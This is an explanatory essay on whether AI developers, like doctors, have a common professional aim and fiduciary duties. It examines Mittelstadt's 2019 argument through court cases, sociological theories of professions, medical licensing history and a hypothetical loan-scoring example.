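# Fiduciary duties and common aims in professional ethics, and whether AI developers have an equivalent

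## The comparison between AI development and medicine

A common aim is a goal that the members of an occupation share and treat as the point of their work. A fiduciary duty is the obligation of someone who holds power over another person's interests to use that power for that person's benefit. Doctors have both, since they work for their patients' health and owe each patient loyalty. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that the people who design, train and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems have neither. Mittelstadt concluded that ethical principles would probably guide these developers less well than they guide doctors.

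### A doctor and an engineer who objected

Raymond Brovont ran the emergency department of a hospital in Overland Park, Kansas, for subsidiaries of EmCare, a company that supplies hospitals with doctors. For eighteen hours a day the department normally had one doctor, who had to leave whenever a patient elsewhere in the building stopped breathing or suffered cardiac arrest. After an expansion brought the hospital to 343 beds and added a children's emergency room, that doctor might be needed in three places at once. Brovont objected repeatedly. As the Missouri Court of Appeals recounts in *Brovont v. KS-I Medical Services, P.A.* (2020), an EmCare executive replied to the doctors that many staffing decisions were "financially motivated" and that "Profits are in everyone's best interest." Brovont then sent a letter of protest that all twenty-two doctors in the department supported. In January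 2017 the executive removed him, and soon afterwards barred him from EmCare's other hospitals in the region.

Brovont sued, and a jury awarded him nearly $29 million. The trial judge cut that by more than half, but the appeals court restored most of it. The state's supreme court declined to hear the company's appeal, and Brovont collected the money, as the Kansas City radio station KCUR (2021) reported.

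Devin Kim, an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, says that he too lost his job for pressing a safety concern. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that his supervisor rejected the safety mechanisms he wanted for the chatbot Grok and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Kim sued in June 2026. xAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

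Both men relied on general rules that protect employees in any occupation. Missouri's version requires the employee to show that the employer actually broke a law, regulation or government rule; a sincere belief that a practice is unsafe is not enough. Brovont could meet that test, because federal law requires an emergency department to have a doctor available to examine anyone who arrives, and a trauma centre of Overland Park's level must keep a doctor in the department at all times. The passage of Kim's complaint that Claims Journal quotes contains nothing that specific. In it, he alleges that neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts, from fomenting discrimination to proliferating weapons of mass destruction.

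A doctor can also appeal to the profession's own rules. Under the World Medical Association's *International Code of Medical Ethics* (2022), a physician's primary duty is to the health and well-being of individual patients. Physicians must not let benefit to their institution influence their judgement, or change a sound medical judgement because they are told to. They should report conditions that prevent good care, and support colleagues who uphold the code. In the United States, the American Medical Association's *Follow principles in 6 key areas to protect employed physicians* puts patient welfare ahead of the employer's economic interests and opposes retaliation against doctors who speak up for patients.

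Two large computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, also have codes of ethics, but Mittelstadt judged them short and theoretical. Their harshest penalty is expulsion, and since most countries don't require a licence to write software, an expelled member can keep working.

The doctor's advantage had limits, though. After Brovont was dismissed, his colleagues fell into what one witness called "complete silence", and the staffing policy did not change. He received legal compensation four years later, but that did not add a second doctor to the emergency department.

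### Fiduciary duty and moral community

Fiduciary duties arise where one side has knowledge or power that the other cannot check. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a paper on conversational AI, gives the example of a patient who is vulnerable because the doctor has expertise the patient lacks. The law responds with a duty of loyalty, which forbids undisclosed conflicts of interest and unauthorised profit from the position. A doctor who steers a patient towards an unnecessary operation to earn the fee has broken this duty, although a car dealer may steer a customer towards a more expensive model. Lawyers owe the same kind of loyalty to clients, investment advisers to the people they advise, and guardians to children. A breach can bring substantial financial penalties.

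Salaried doctors owe loyalty to both their employers and their patients, and the two can conflict. In most American states, employees owe their employer a legal duty of loyalty, but for a physician "the duty to patients is paramount", according to a guide quoted in the American Medical Association's *Why professional judgment needs to be in your employment contract*. AI developers also owe their companies the ordinary loyalty of employees, but Mittelstadt finds that they have no second duty that would outrank it.

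A moral community is a group of practitioners who share training and hold one another to common aims and values. Mittelstadt treats membership of such a community as a defining quality of a profession, though other writers define professions differently. He concedes that doctors disagree about what health is and how to promote it, but thinks doctors' interests remain aligned with their patients' "at some fundamental level". The twenty-two doctors behind Brovont's letter acted as a moral community, but they fell silent after his dismissal, which shows how quickly an employer can break up such a community.

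### Principlism and the AI principles of 2019

Medical ethics has a standard method for reasoning about hard cases, called principlism, which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in their textbook *Principles of biomedical ethics*. It starts from four principles: respect for autonomy (the patient's right to decide), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. None automatically outranks the others. People using the method specify each principle by turning it into a rule for a kind of case, and balance the principles where they conflict.

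The World Medical Association's code, for example, specifies respect for autonomy as a rule that the doctor must obtain informed consent before treating a patient. If patients cannot make their own decisions, the doctor works with a trusted representative. In an emergency with no representative available, the doctor may begin treatment in the patient's best interests.

Balancing the principles against each other is harder. In *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz describes a patient who refuses a painful treatment and accepts a shorter but more pleasant life. Beneficence might favour treatment, while autonomy favours the refusal. The American Medical Association's 1847 code required patients to obey their physicians promptly, but its current code allows a competent patient to refuse any recommended treatment. Nobody could have derived that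 change from the principles alone; doctors and their critics worked it out over more than a century. Even now, Mittelstadt notes, doctors rarely cite the principles explicitly in clinical decisions. They follow hospital policies and precedents that already incorporate the principles.

By 2019, companies, governments and associations had written many sets of principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019), found 84 such documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Only three were written specifically for developers or designers outside the issuing organisation.

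Mittelstadt wrote that these efforts had "seemingly converged" on something close to the four principles of medicine. The comparison goes back to *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), which examined six sets of AI principles containing 47 principles in all. It found that the four medical principles covered most of their content, and it added a fifth, explicability, which means that people should be able to understand how a system works and know who answers for it.

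The principles in the larger survey match medicine's less closely. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Beneficence came next with 41, then autonomy with 34. Only two of medicine's four principles were therefore among the five most common. No principle appeared in every document, and the issuers often meant different things by the same word, so they agreed less than the comparison with medicine suggests. This barely weakens Mittelstadt's argument, which concerns what happens after people have agreed on principles.

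### Mittelstadt's argument

Mittelstadt does not number his steps. Put in order, they come to five premises, the last of which follows from the others and supports his call for stronger regulation:

1. The members of a profession share an aim, and in medicine that aim is the good of a particular party, the patient, whose interests come first.
2. This aim, and the fiduciary duty that formalises it, make ethical principles usable, because practitioners who must interpret a principle know whose interests they are meant to serve.
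3. Sanctions and self-governance (a profession's setting of its own standards and discipline of its own members) hold practitioners to the duty.
4. AI development has no such aim, duty or sanctions.
5. Ethical principles will therefore guide AI developers less well than they guide doctors.

The comparison depends mostly on the link between a common aim and the usefulness of principles. Mittelstadt holds that without a patient, ethical decision-making becomes competitive rather than cooperative, with developers, customers and the people a system affects each pursuing their own interests.

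Mittelstadt's claim about AI development is limited to the private sector and to the law as it stood in 2019. He allows that when developers build systems for public bodies, a commitment to the public interest may be implicit in the institutions. He also says that if a regulatory framework emerged with clear fiduciary duties towards users and data subjects (the people whose data a system processes), the principled approach "could be deemed successful". He suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly claims that the AI industry as a whole has no common goal of any kind and that market demand sets its direction. Mittelstadt too writes that AI development lacks a common goal, though he also says, more cautiously, that the aims of developers, users and affected people do not necessarily align.

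The conclusion also depends on the assumption that nothing else makes up for the missing duties. Mittelstadt considers two possible substitutes, reputation and conscience. Fear for its reputation may push a company to behave well, but only while the public is paying attention. Individual developers may act on conscience, as in the protests at Google over military work, but those who do often suffer serious personal consequences. He finds it unacceptable that people's vital interests should depend on either.

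Véliz draws a more hopeful lesson from the same comparison. Almost no hospitals had ethics committees before the 1970s, but hospitals set them up after scandals and new technology forced them to act, and Véliz thinks technology companies could do the same. Véliz also argues that a code with enough legitimacy can have "teeth" even when it is not law, because a profession can suspend or expel those who break it. But expulsion hurts doctors because they cannot practise without a licence. Véliz accepts this, and wants licences for computer scientists and a duty of loyalty from technology companies to their users. The two writers disagree mainly about how readily AI development could copy what medicine has.

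Mittelstadt writes that AI development, unlike medicine, also lacks a long professional history with well-defined norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and robust legal and professional accountability.

### Hospitals face commercial pressure too

Mittelstadt acknowledges that medicine is also a business, but calls the similarity to AI development superficial. Hospitals have to stay solvent and weigh individual patients against public health goals, and private companies develop many new therapies. But strict regulation keeps medical institutions, both public and private, from putting profit ahead of the welfare of patients and research participants. AI companies face some regulation, such as data protection law, but he describes its impact as variable and its scope as limited. He adds that health professionals feel less commercial pressure than developers do, but he doesn't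 measure the pressure on either group.

Brovont's case partly supports this answer, since regulation gave him grounds to sue, but it also shows that strict rules on paper can leave patients exposed. Inspectors from the American College of Surgeons found in 2015 that the hospital's policy broke the trauma-centre requirements. They let the hospital keep its status provided it fixed the problem, and it had not done so when Brovont lost his job. Regulations also prohibited for-profit corporations from owning physician practices, but EmCare got round this by making a doctor the nominal owner of each subsidiary. One doctor in Dallas owned between 275 and 300 of them at any given time, managed none, and drew a salary while the profits went to EmCare. A single lawsuit cannot show how often regulation fails in this way.

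This answer also creates a difficulty for Mittelstadt's argument. If regulation is what protects patients from a profit-seeking employer, the common aim and the fiduciary duty may explain less of medicine's success than he needs them to. Inspecting AI companies might then matter more than organizing their staff into a profession. Mittelstadt could reply that regulation and the common aim belong together, because he sees medical regulation as the formal recognition of a solidarity that doctors and patients already have. Evidence would be needed to settle whether the solidarity or the regulation contributes more to medicine's success.

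### What evidence can test the premises

Whether a profession has a common aim depends partly on how "profession" is defined, so theories of the professions are relevant. Comparisons with other occupations are also relevant, because an occupation with firm ethical standards but no one in a position like the patient's would suggest that medicine is a special case and a poor comparison for AI development.

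To test the claim that such an aim makes principles usable, researchers can compare how practitioners make decisions with and without a patient or client to put first. Court judgments and licensing board records can show whether sanctions hold doctors to their duty. If boards seldom act, the threat of losing a licence cannot explain much of doctors' conduct.

Identifying what AI development lacks requires evidence about law, attitudes and behaviour. Statutes and contracts show which duties exist. In *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019), the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of his paper, Mittelstadt said that developers, "while often well-meaning", will often put commercial interests before public ones. Researchers can use surveys to check this. The record of AI companies and their employees shows what people do when these interests conflict, which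 may differ from what they say in surveys.

The conclusion is a prediction that can't be tested directly, because nobody can rerun the history of medicine without its duties to see whether the principles would have worked anyway. The closest substitute is an experiment that compares the behavior of people who take on a code, an oath or a fiduciary duty with that of people who do the same task without one.

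## What makes an occupation a profession

Mittelstadt's first premise is that the members of a profession share an aim, and that in medicine this aim is the good of one party, the patient. AI development might lack a feature of every profession, or only a feature of medicine. Sociologists and philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about which features a profession must have. *Revisiting the concept of a profession*, a review of published explanations of the term, found an ethical element in all of them except the dictionary definitions. There is much less agreement on whether a profession also needs clients or the power to punish its members.

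### Lists of traits

Abraham Flexner's *Is Social Work A Profession?* (1915), an address to a conference of charity workers in Baltimore, set out six criteria for a profession. The work is intellectual, and the practitioner carries large personal responsibility. It draws on science and learning, applies them to a definite practical end, and uses a technique that schools can teach. Its practitioners organise themselves, and their motives become increasingly altruistic.

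Flexner, an educational reformer, started from law, medicine and preaching as undisputed professions and tested other occupations against them. Plumbing failed, partly because plumbers still worked too much for their own profit. Pharmacy failed because pharmacists carried out physicians' decisions. Engineering, literature, painting and music all passed. On this account, a profession therefore doesn't need clients. It doesn't need sanctions either, since novelists can't be struck off a register. Flexner treated even altruism as only a tendency, and admitted that organisations of doctors, lawyers and teachers were still apt to look out first for "number one".

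AI developers easily meet the criteria of intellect, learning and teachable technique, but the criterion of a definite end is harder to meet. Flexner denied that social work was a profession largely because he saw it as an aspect of work in many fields rather than a field of its own. AI development seems to have the same problem if its end is whatever the systems are for, since the same techniques serve hospitals, advertisers and armies. If its end is to build working systems, that end is about as definite as an engineer's. It is also doubtful that AI developers have the personal responsibility Flexner required. He said a professional is "not under orders", but an AI company decides what its developers build and when to release it. This makes developers look like pharmacists, whom Flexner excluded, although a strict reading of the criterion would also exclude many salaried engineers, whom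 he counted as professionals.

Ernest Greenwood, who taught social work at Berkeley, gave a shorter list of a profession's attributes in 1957: systematic theory, authority that its clients recognise, powers and privileges granted by the community, a code of ethics, and a culture of its own. His list does require clients, whom he distinguished from customers. Customers decide what they want and judge whether they got it, while clients must leave much of that judgement to the professional. Most AI companies have customers in this sense, so AI development fails Greenwood's second criterion, authority that clients recognise.

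The sociologist Harold Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, put more weight on what he called the service ideal. *Fighting the Enemy Within?*, a later article on care work, summarises this ideal as using professional knowledge for clients' benefit and not seeking to maximise profit. In Wilensky's data on 490 professors, lawyers and engineers, loyalties to profession, employer and client often clashed. He concluded that working in a bureaucracy may weaken the service ideal more than it threatens autonomy, so employees may keep control of technical decisions but lose sight of whom those decisions are supposed to serve. This is a plausible risk for AI developers, who have considerable technical freedom but work for companies that choose the goals.

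Wilensky also found that practitioners oriented towards their clients were harder for colleagues to control, and that professional norms suffered. Mittelstadt's picture of medicine combines loyalty to the patient with a moral community that holds doctors to it, but Wilensky's finding suggests that the two can conflict. The conflict may be milder than this suggests, because pleasing clients is different from protecting their interests. A doctor who refuses to prescribe an unnecessary tranquilliser disappoints the patient but follows both the duty to the patient and the professional norm.

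The sociologist Julius Roth pointed out in 1974 that lists of this kind tend to repeat occupations' flattering descriptions of themselves. Occupations have wanted to be called professions. Looking back on his article in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) wrote that he was "astonished" by how many leaders of professional associations had asked him to solve their problem of achieving professional status. Even an accurate list of what doctors and lawyers have in common may not show which of those traits makes them behave well.

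### Community and purpose

William Goode's *Community Within a Community* (1957) offers a reason why the traits occur together. Clients bring professionals problems they cannot solve themselves, which gives professionals unusual opportunities to exploit them. A profession therefore controls its members closely. It selects recruits, sometimes isolates them for years of training, instils its values and punishes the wrong attitudes. Members accept this control partly because it protects them from outsiders. For example, colleagues know that some errors of judgement are bound to happen, and judge them more leniently than a client would. The profession as a whole gains prestige and income, and Goode thought the highest rewards were likely to go to members who met their obligations.

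Goode argues that a profession needs control over its members because clients are vulnerable, and that the professional community supplies this control. AI developers have some features of such a community, including a shared technical language, a sense of identity and, often, the same university training. But the group has no clear boundary and little power over its members, and the people most exposed to exploitation deal with a company rather than a developer.

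In *After Virtue*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre explained shared purpose in a way that does not depend on having a client. He calls a cooperative activity a practice if it has its own standards of excellence and offers goods that people can obtain only by pursuing it well. ProPEL Matters' *MacIntyre on practices and education* (2015) retells his example of a child who learns chess for a reward of candy. The child has no reason not to cheat while candy is the only goal, but once the child values good chess, cheating defeats the point of playing.

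On MacIntyre's account, medicine is a practice and a hospital is an institution. Institutions have to deal in money, power and status, and he thinks they constantly threaten to corrupt the practices they house. Practitioners' virtues protect against this, because without justice, courage and truthfulness, practices "could not resist the corrupting power of institutions". The EmCare executive who told doctors that profits were in everyone's best interest was speaking for an institution in this sense.

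MacIntyre counts physics as a practice, and machine-learning research probably qualifies for the same reasons. Researchers can care about a well-designed experiment as chess players care about a good game. AI development might then have a common aim, but that aim would be of little use to Mittelstadt, because excellence in a practice need not benefit anyone in particular. For example, a technically beautiful face-recognition system can serve a police state. Mittelstadt needs a narrower kind of aim, namely the good of a patient-like party, meaning a person or group whose interests the practitioner must put first when interests conflict.

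Edmund Pellegrino, a physician and philosopher, supplied that narrower aim. *Pellegrino, MacIntyre, and the internal morality of clinical medicine* (Symons, 2019) describes how he built on MacIntyre by treating medicine as a practice whose goals are the patient's medical, human and spiritual good. *The "Telos" of Medicine and the Good of the Patient* (Pellegrino, 2005) starts from the meeting between a doctor and a sick person who is anxious, dependent and easy to exploit. Pellegrino argues that medicine by its nature exists to help that person, so doctors cannot exchange this aim for another. The aim gives doctors duties to keep the patient's trust, restrain self-interest and not practise beyond their expertise.

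In Pellegrino's account, the patient's good has four levels, and the higher ones take precedence. The lowest is the medical good, such as restored function or relief from pain. The second is the patient's own view of a good life, the third is the good of the patient as a human being, which includes dignity, and the highest is the spiritual good. A blood transfusion may be medically right for a Jehovah's Witness, but Pellegrino holds that it could never heal, because it would violate the patient's highest good.

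Pellegrino's account is probably the best philosophical support for Mittelstadt's claim that a common aim makes principles usable. He derives the principles of medical ethics from the patient's good. Respect for autonomy matters, for instance, because overriding patients' choices injures their dignity. When two principles seem to conflict, the doctor can ask what would be good for this patient, since both principles derive from that good. Pellegrino thought it was a firmer basis than the "common morality" on which Beauchamp and Childress rest their four principles.

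Pellegrino extended the scheme to law, teaching and the ministry, where people in need seek justice, knowledge and union with God. AI development fits the scheme poorly. Someone in despair who confides in a chatbot is in much the condition he describes, but the chatbot's developers never meet that person, and they built it for millions of others too.

Pellegrino's account also limits what Mittelstadt can claim for medicine, because it covers clinical medicine, the treatment of a particular sick person. Pellegrino assigns other ends to other branches: knowledge to the basic sciences, and the health of the whole community to social medicine. An AI developer may be closer to a laboratory scientist or a public-health official, neither of whom has a single patient to put first, than to a doctor treating a patient. Pellegrino wanted the same conception of the human good to guide research and social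 medicine, but he acknowledged that tensions could arise.

Doctors and ethicists disagree about whether medicine has a built-in end. An international project of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, reached no consensus on medicine's goals, and all but one of its contributors preferred to see those goals as set by people through public debate. Pellegrino blamed the lack of consensus on too broad a definition of medicine. But if the majority was right, society can set goals for AI developers as it can for doctors, which puts AI development in a better position than his theory implies.

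### Bayles on what professionals owe clients

Michael Bayles (1981), in *The Professional-Client Relationship*, asked who should make which decisions. On the agency model, the client decides and the professional carries out instructions, like a lawyer who acts as a "hired gun". Bayles objected that professionals have obligations to third parties, exercise independent judgement and can usually refuse a client. On the contract model, the two bargain as equals. But the professional knows more, the client usually has more at stake, and a person with an acute illness cannot shop around.

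Paternalism makes the opposite mistake by letting the professional decide for the client, as a parent decides for a child, on the grounds that the professional knows better. Bayles replied that professional knowledge does not include knowledge of the client's values. A doctor can advise bed rest, but a patient who is about to complete an important business deal may reasonably decide to keep working.

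Bayles preferred a fiduciary model, which falls between contract and paternalism. The professional advises and proposes, the client decides, and the professional owes the client honesty, candour and loyalty. *The fiduciary relationship*, a textbook chapter that takes the same approach, describes professional and client as partners working on the client's problem.

Bayles noticed that the case for special protection weakens when clients have experts of their own. Companies that hire consulting engineers often have experience of such work, and governments often employ engineers who can advise them. Many organisations that buy AI also have relevant expertise. A bank that orders a credit-scoring system may have data scientists who can test it, so an ordinary contract might protect the bank well enough. A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain is much more like a patient, though switching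 to another chatbot is easier than changing doctors in an emergency.

The person whose loan application the bank's AI system scores is an affected third party, someone who neither bought the system nor chose to use it. Bayles treats obligations to third persons as limits on what a professional may do for a client, not as a requirement to put third persons first. If the developer owed a fiduciary duty to the bank, it would have to favour the bank over applicants whenever their interests conflicted, within those limits. A fiduciary duty for AI developers could therefore leave the most exposed people no better off, or even worse off, unless the law named them as the beneficiaries. Mittelstadt suggests duties towards users and data subjects, which would cover these people. But developers would still have to choose between applicants who compete for the same loans, whereas a doctor can usually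 attend to one patient at a time.

The fiduciary model allows for professions without clients. Bayles distinguished consulting professionals, such as doctors and lawyers in private practice, from scholarly ones, such as scientists, who usually work for a salary and may have no personal clients. Most AI developers would belong in the scholarly group.

### Davis's moral ideal

Michael Davis, an American philosopher of professional ethics, defines a profession without mentioning clients. On his account, people in one occupation form a profession when they organise voluntarily to earn their living by openly serving a moral ideal. The ideal must demand more of them than law, the market and ordinary morality already do, and they must pursue it by permissible means. *Profession and Professionalism*, an encyclopedia entry, calls this definition Socratic because philosophers reach it by putting a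 draft to practitioners, answering the revised version with counter-examples, and continuing until everyone is satisfied. Davis also leaves higher education out of the definition, which annoys many professionals.

The word "openly" explains how the duty arises. People who present themselves as members of a profession benefit from its good name, which depends on other members keeping to its standard. Taking that benefit while ignoring the standard is a kind of cheating, like breaking the rules of a game one has freely joined. Davis has also argued that a shared code makes it easier to stand up to an employer. An employer can easily find someone less scrupulous to replace an employee who refuses an order on grounds of private conscience, but not when everyone qualified for the job is bound by the same code.

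Under this definition, AI developers could become a profession by organising around an ideal and publicly committing themselves to it, even without patients, a licence or a statute. So far, most have not. The codes of the ACM and IEEE come closest to such a commitment, but they cover computing in general and don't bind developers who never joined. The principles that AI companies publish don't count, because a company is an employer, not a group of practitioners.

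The same openness is the definition's weakness here, because it explains how practitioners come to have a duty but gives no assurance that they will keep it. Mittelstadt complained that AI already had plenty of declared ideals in 2019.

| Account | Needs a client? | Needs a fiduciary duty? | Needs a common aim? | Needs sanctions? | Does AI development qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexner | No | No | Yes, a definite practical end | No | Partly; independence is doubtful |
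| Greenwood | Yes | Not as a legal duty | Yes, through shared values | Yes | No; it mostly has customers |
| Wilensky | Yes | In substance | Yes, service to clients | Yes, control by colleagues | No |
| Goode | Usually | Not as a legal duty | Yes, shared values | Yes | No; little power over members |
| MacIntyre (on practices) | No | No | Yes, excellence in the practice | No; relies on virtue | Probably |
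| Pellegrino | Yes | In substance | Yes, the good of the person served | No; relies on character | No |
| Bayles (on client relations) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only where a client depends on the developer |
| Davis | No | No | Yes, a moral ideal | No | Not yet, but it could |

Almost all of these accounts require shared aims or values, which supports the general half of Mittelstadt's premise. Only theorists who had chiefly the helping professions in mind treat a client as essential. Mittelstadt's argument that principles will not guide AI developers because they have no patient therefore depends on a further claim, that a moral ideal with no particular beneficiary is too vague to settle hard cases, which no definition of "profession" can establish.

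### Professions as monopolies

From the 1970s, many sociologists stopped asking what traits professions have and began asking how professions gained their power. Eliot Freidson, writing on medicine in 1970, described a bargain between the profession and the state. In a passage quoted in *Professional Licensure Organizational Behavior and the Public Interest*, the state takes guidance from the profession, supports its standards and protects it from rivals. The profession can then "control virtually all facets of its work" without serious interference from lay people.

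Magali Sarfatti Larson's *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) analysed professionalisation as a market strategy. An occupation turns scarce knowledge into income and status by standardising its training and restricting who may sell the service. Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) added that occupations compete for jurisdiction, the recognised right to deal with a certain kind of problem. In the 1920s, for example, psychiatrists challenged lawyers for control over society's response to crime by arguing that criminal behaviour was a psychiatric matter.

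Ethical commitments help an occupation win a monopoly over its work, because a group that promises to put clients first has a better case than one that admits it wants higher fees. Steven Brint, in *Professional Responsibility in an Age of Experts and Large Organizations*, notes that claims to high ethical standards often serve as cover for self-interest. If they are only cover, Mittelstadt has compared AI developers with the way doctors promote themselves rather than the way they practise.

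The best reply is that duties can bind people whatever the motives of those who first proclaimed them. A doctor who cites the profession's code against an employer relies on what it requires, whether its drafters wanted to help patients or ruin their competitors. The sociologist Talcott Parsons had already argued in 1939 that professionals need not be less selfish than business people, but work in institutions that reward different conduct. On Goode's account too, selfish members have a reason to meet their obligations if prestige and referrals go to those who do. Freidson himself became more sympathetic to the professions, and his *Professionalism* (2001) defended them as an alternative to control by markets or managers.

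This reply shows only that professional duties can be real. The sceptics predict that a profession that mainly protects its own market will pursue unlicensed rivals eagerly and rarely discipline its own members, and checking this would help to decide whether the duties are real.

Their theory may also explain why AI developers have shown little interest in becoming a profession. Doctors organised to escape crowded markets and low incomes. AI developers with scarce skills already earn high salaries without a legal monopoly, so they have less to gain from accepting duties in exchange for one.

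### Did the aim or the organisation come first?

AI development may have to wait for a common aim to emerge if such aims produce professional organisation. If the reverse is true, a licensing law or a strong association could create a common aim. Wilensky found that the established professions had followed a typical path, and attributed the exceptions to struggles for power. People begin to do the work full time, then set up schools, then associations, and then win legal protection. A formal code of ethics tends to come at the end, which suggests that organisation comes before common aims.

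American medicine did not follow this order. Many states had licensing laws in the early nineteenth century, most of them weak, and in the 1830s and 1840s most of those states repealed them or stopped enforcing them. Almost anyone could then practise, and orthodox doctors competed with homeopaths, who gave extremely diluted remedies, and with several schools of herbalists. The American Medical Association adopted its code of ethics at its founding in 1847, decades before effective licensing returned.

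The code set out duties to patients, but the association could not stop anybody from practising. Its most contentious rule barred members from consulting with rival practitioners who followed an "exclusive dogma", which in practice meant chiefly homeopaths. The rule is a strong example for the sceptics, though a doctor who sincerely believed that homeopathy was useless could have defended it as a protection for patients.

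States began to pass stronger licensing laws in the 1870s. West Virginia's required a doctor to hold a diploma from a reputable medical college, to have practised in the state for ten years, or to pass an examination. Frank Dent had practised there for about six years and held a diploma from a college in Cincinnati that taught "eclectic" medicine, one of the rival schools of thought. The state board rejected the diploma, and a court fined him $50 for practising without a certificate. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889) the United States Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that patients cannot easily judge a doctor's learning and have to rely on the assurance of a licence. By about 1900 nearly every state licensed doctors.

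The association became a mass organisation only then, growing from about 8,000 members in 1900 to about 70,000, roughly half of the country's doctors, in 1910. That year Flexner, who would address the social workers five years later, published a survey of 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada that condemned most of them. The number of American schools was already falling, and it dropped from about 160 around 1905 to about 80 in the early 1920s. The survivors taught a more uniform and scientific course. The closures also did serious harm by eliminating five of the seven medical schools for Black students.

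The stated aim clearly came before the institutions. Pellegrino traces it to the Hippocratic Oath, in which doctors promise to act for the patient's benefit. The oath is more than two thousand years older than any American licensing board. Brint also puts the client relationship before the organisation, and says the professions' later talk of social responsibility grew out of the bonds of trust that doctors and others who worked for fees developed with their clients. But an oath shows only what some doctors professed. The moral community that Mittelstadt describes hardly existed across American medicine in 1850. Schools, associations and licensing laws built much of it over the next seventy years. It is uncertain how far they also made doctors more loyal to patients, because bacteriology and safer surgery were transforming what doctors could do in the same period.

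Legal scholars now disagree over the same question in AI, whether agreed standards must come before professional status. Bryan Choi doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard of care, because the field is young and has not agreed on its standards. Chinmayi Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, replies that these are reasons to professionalise it, since licensing and self-governance would force the field to mature. The history of medicine partly supports Sharma. In 1847 American doctors disagreed about how to treat most serious diseases, and they agreed on training after they had organised. But those doctors already had patients and could all say whom their work was for, which an association of AI developers would have to settle first.

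## Whether ethical decisions need a patient

Mittelstadt's second premise is that practitioners can use ethical principles because they know whom their work is for. If he is right, AI developers could adopt all four principles of medical ethics and still not know what to build. But engineers, auditors and public-health officials also make ethical decisions, mostly without anyone in the patient's position.

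### How a patient makes principles usable

Mittelstadt mostly asserts the link between patient and principles, but his remarks on solidarity, norms and trust suggest how it might work. Suppose a surgeon is deciding whether to replace a frail 80-year-old man's hip. The operation would earn the hospital money and give a trainee practice, but it might leave the man worse off.

1. The patient supplies a rule of priority. Where the man's interests conflict with those of the hospital or the trainee, his come first.
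2. The rule narrows the ways in which the surgeon may read a vague principle. Beneficence could mean doing good to the hospital's budget or to the trainee's future patients, but here it means doing good to this man.
3. Colleagues can check the decision, because they would ask the same question. An anaesthetist who thinks the operation too risky can say so without first arguing about whom surgery is for.
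4. The man can trust the result. He can't judge the surgical technique, but he knows whose side the surgeon ought to take.

Mittelstadt argues that without a patient, people compete over such decisions instead of cooperating on them. Two surgeons who disagree about the hip want the same outcome, and better evidence may settle their disagreement. When a bank and a rejected applicant disagree about what makes a loan decision fair, each gains from a different answer. Mittelstadt calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", a philosophers' term for ideas that people can reasonably keep disputing because how they interpret them depends on their wider moral and political beliefs. Companies and their critics can sign the same statement about fairness and not discover that they meant different things until somebody has to build a system.

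### Two thresholds for a loan model

In a hypothetical case, a software vendor sells a bank a model that scores loan applicants, and the vendor's developers have to recommend a cut-off score. With threshold A, the bank makes $1.2 million a year in profit and refuses 400 applicants who would have repaid. With the lower threshold B, it makes $1.0 million and refuses 250 such applicants. The bank earns less under B because it also lends to more people who default.

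Each of medicine's four principles can support either choice:

| Principle | Reading that favours A | Reading that favours B |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | A more profitable bank can lend more in later years | 150 more people get loans they can repay |
| Non-maleficence | Fewer people take on debts they can't repay | Fewer people suffer a mistaken refusal |
| Autonomy | The bank decides what risks to take with its money | More applicants can carry out their own plans |
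| Justice | Reliable borrowers don't pay for other people's defaults | More of the people who qualify for a loan get one |

Each of these readings is defensible. More facts would help with some of them, such as how badly a default hurts the borrower. But no fact about the model can show whether $200,000 of profit matters more than 150 mistaken refusals. Once someone says whose interests come first, the choice is easy. It is A if the bank comes first and B if the creditworthy applicants do. Mittelstadt is right, at least, that the principles do not determine which threshold to use, while a priority rule does.

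But the rule needs a limit. If creditworthy applicants always came first, the developers would go beyond B and keep lowering the threshold until the bank lost money and stopped lending. Medicine's rule has limits too, since no hospital buys every treatment that might help one patient, and an insurer or a health service often sets the limit.

A priority rule also gives an answer even when that answer is unethical. "The bank comes first" settles the matter as firmly as "the applicants come first". Mittelstadt therefore has to show that the beneficiary deserves to come first, as well as that having one makes the principles usable.

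### Candidates for the patient's place

The user, meaning the person who operates the system, is the obvious equivalent of a patient when the product is a chatbot. A tenant who asks a chatbot how to fight an eviction depends on its answer much as a patient depends on a doctor's. In the loan example, however, the user is a bank employee who reads the applicant's score. Mittelstadt wants duties towards both "data subjects and users", who here are the applicant and the bank employee. Developers with a duty to put both first would still have to decide what to do when the applicant's interests conflict with the bank's.

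The deployer, here the bank, is easier to identify. It pays the vendor and can tell the vendor what it wants. American engineering once put the paying party first. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) describes the 1912 code of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, which made protecting the client's or employer's interest an engineer's first professional obligation. Critics objected almost at once that such codes required engineers to do little for the public except educate it. Naming a single beneficiary also did not settle every question. The electrical engineers' code allowed payments from suppliers if the client agreed, while the civil engineers' code banned them. A rule that put deployers first would give AI developers a clear common aim, but it would not benefit the applicants.

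Applicants have the strongest moral claim, since the decision affects them most and they have the least say in it. But their interests differ. Those who would repay want B. Some who would default might be better off under A, though they applied for the loan and presumably want it. Existing borrowers may pay higher interest to cover the defaults. Any system that ranks people for something scarce will help some at the expense of others.

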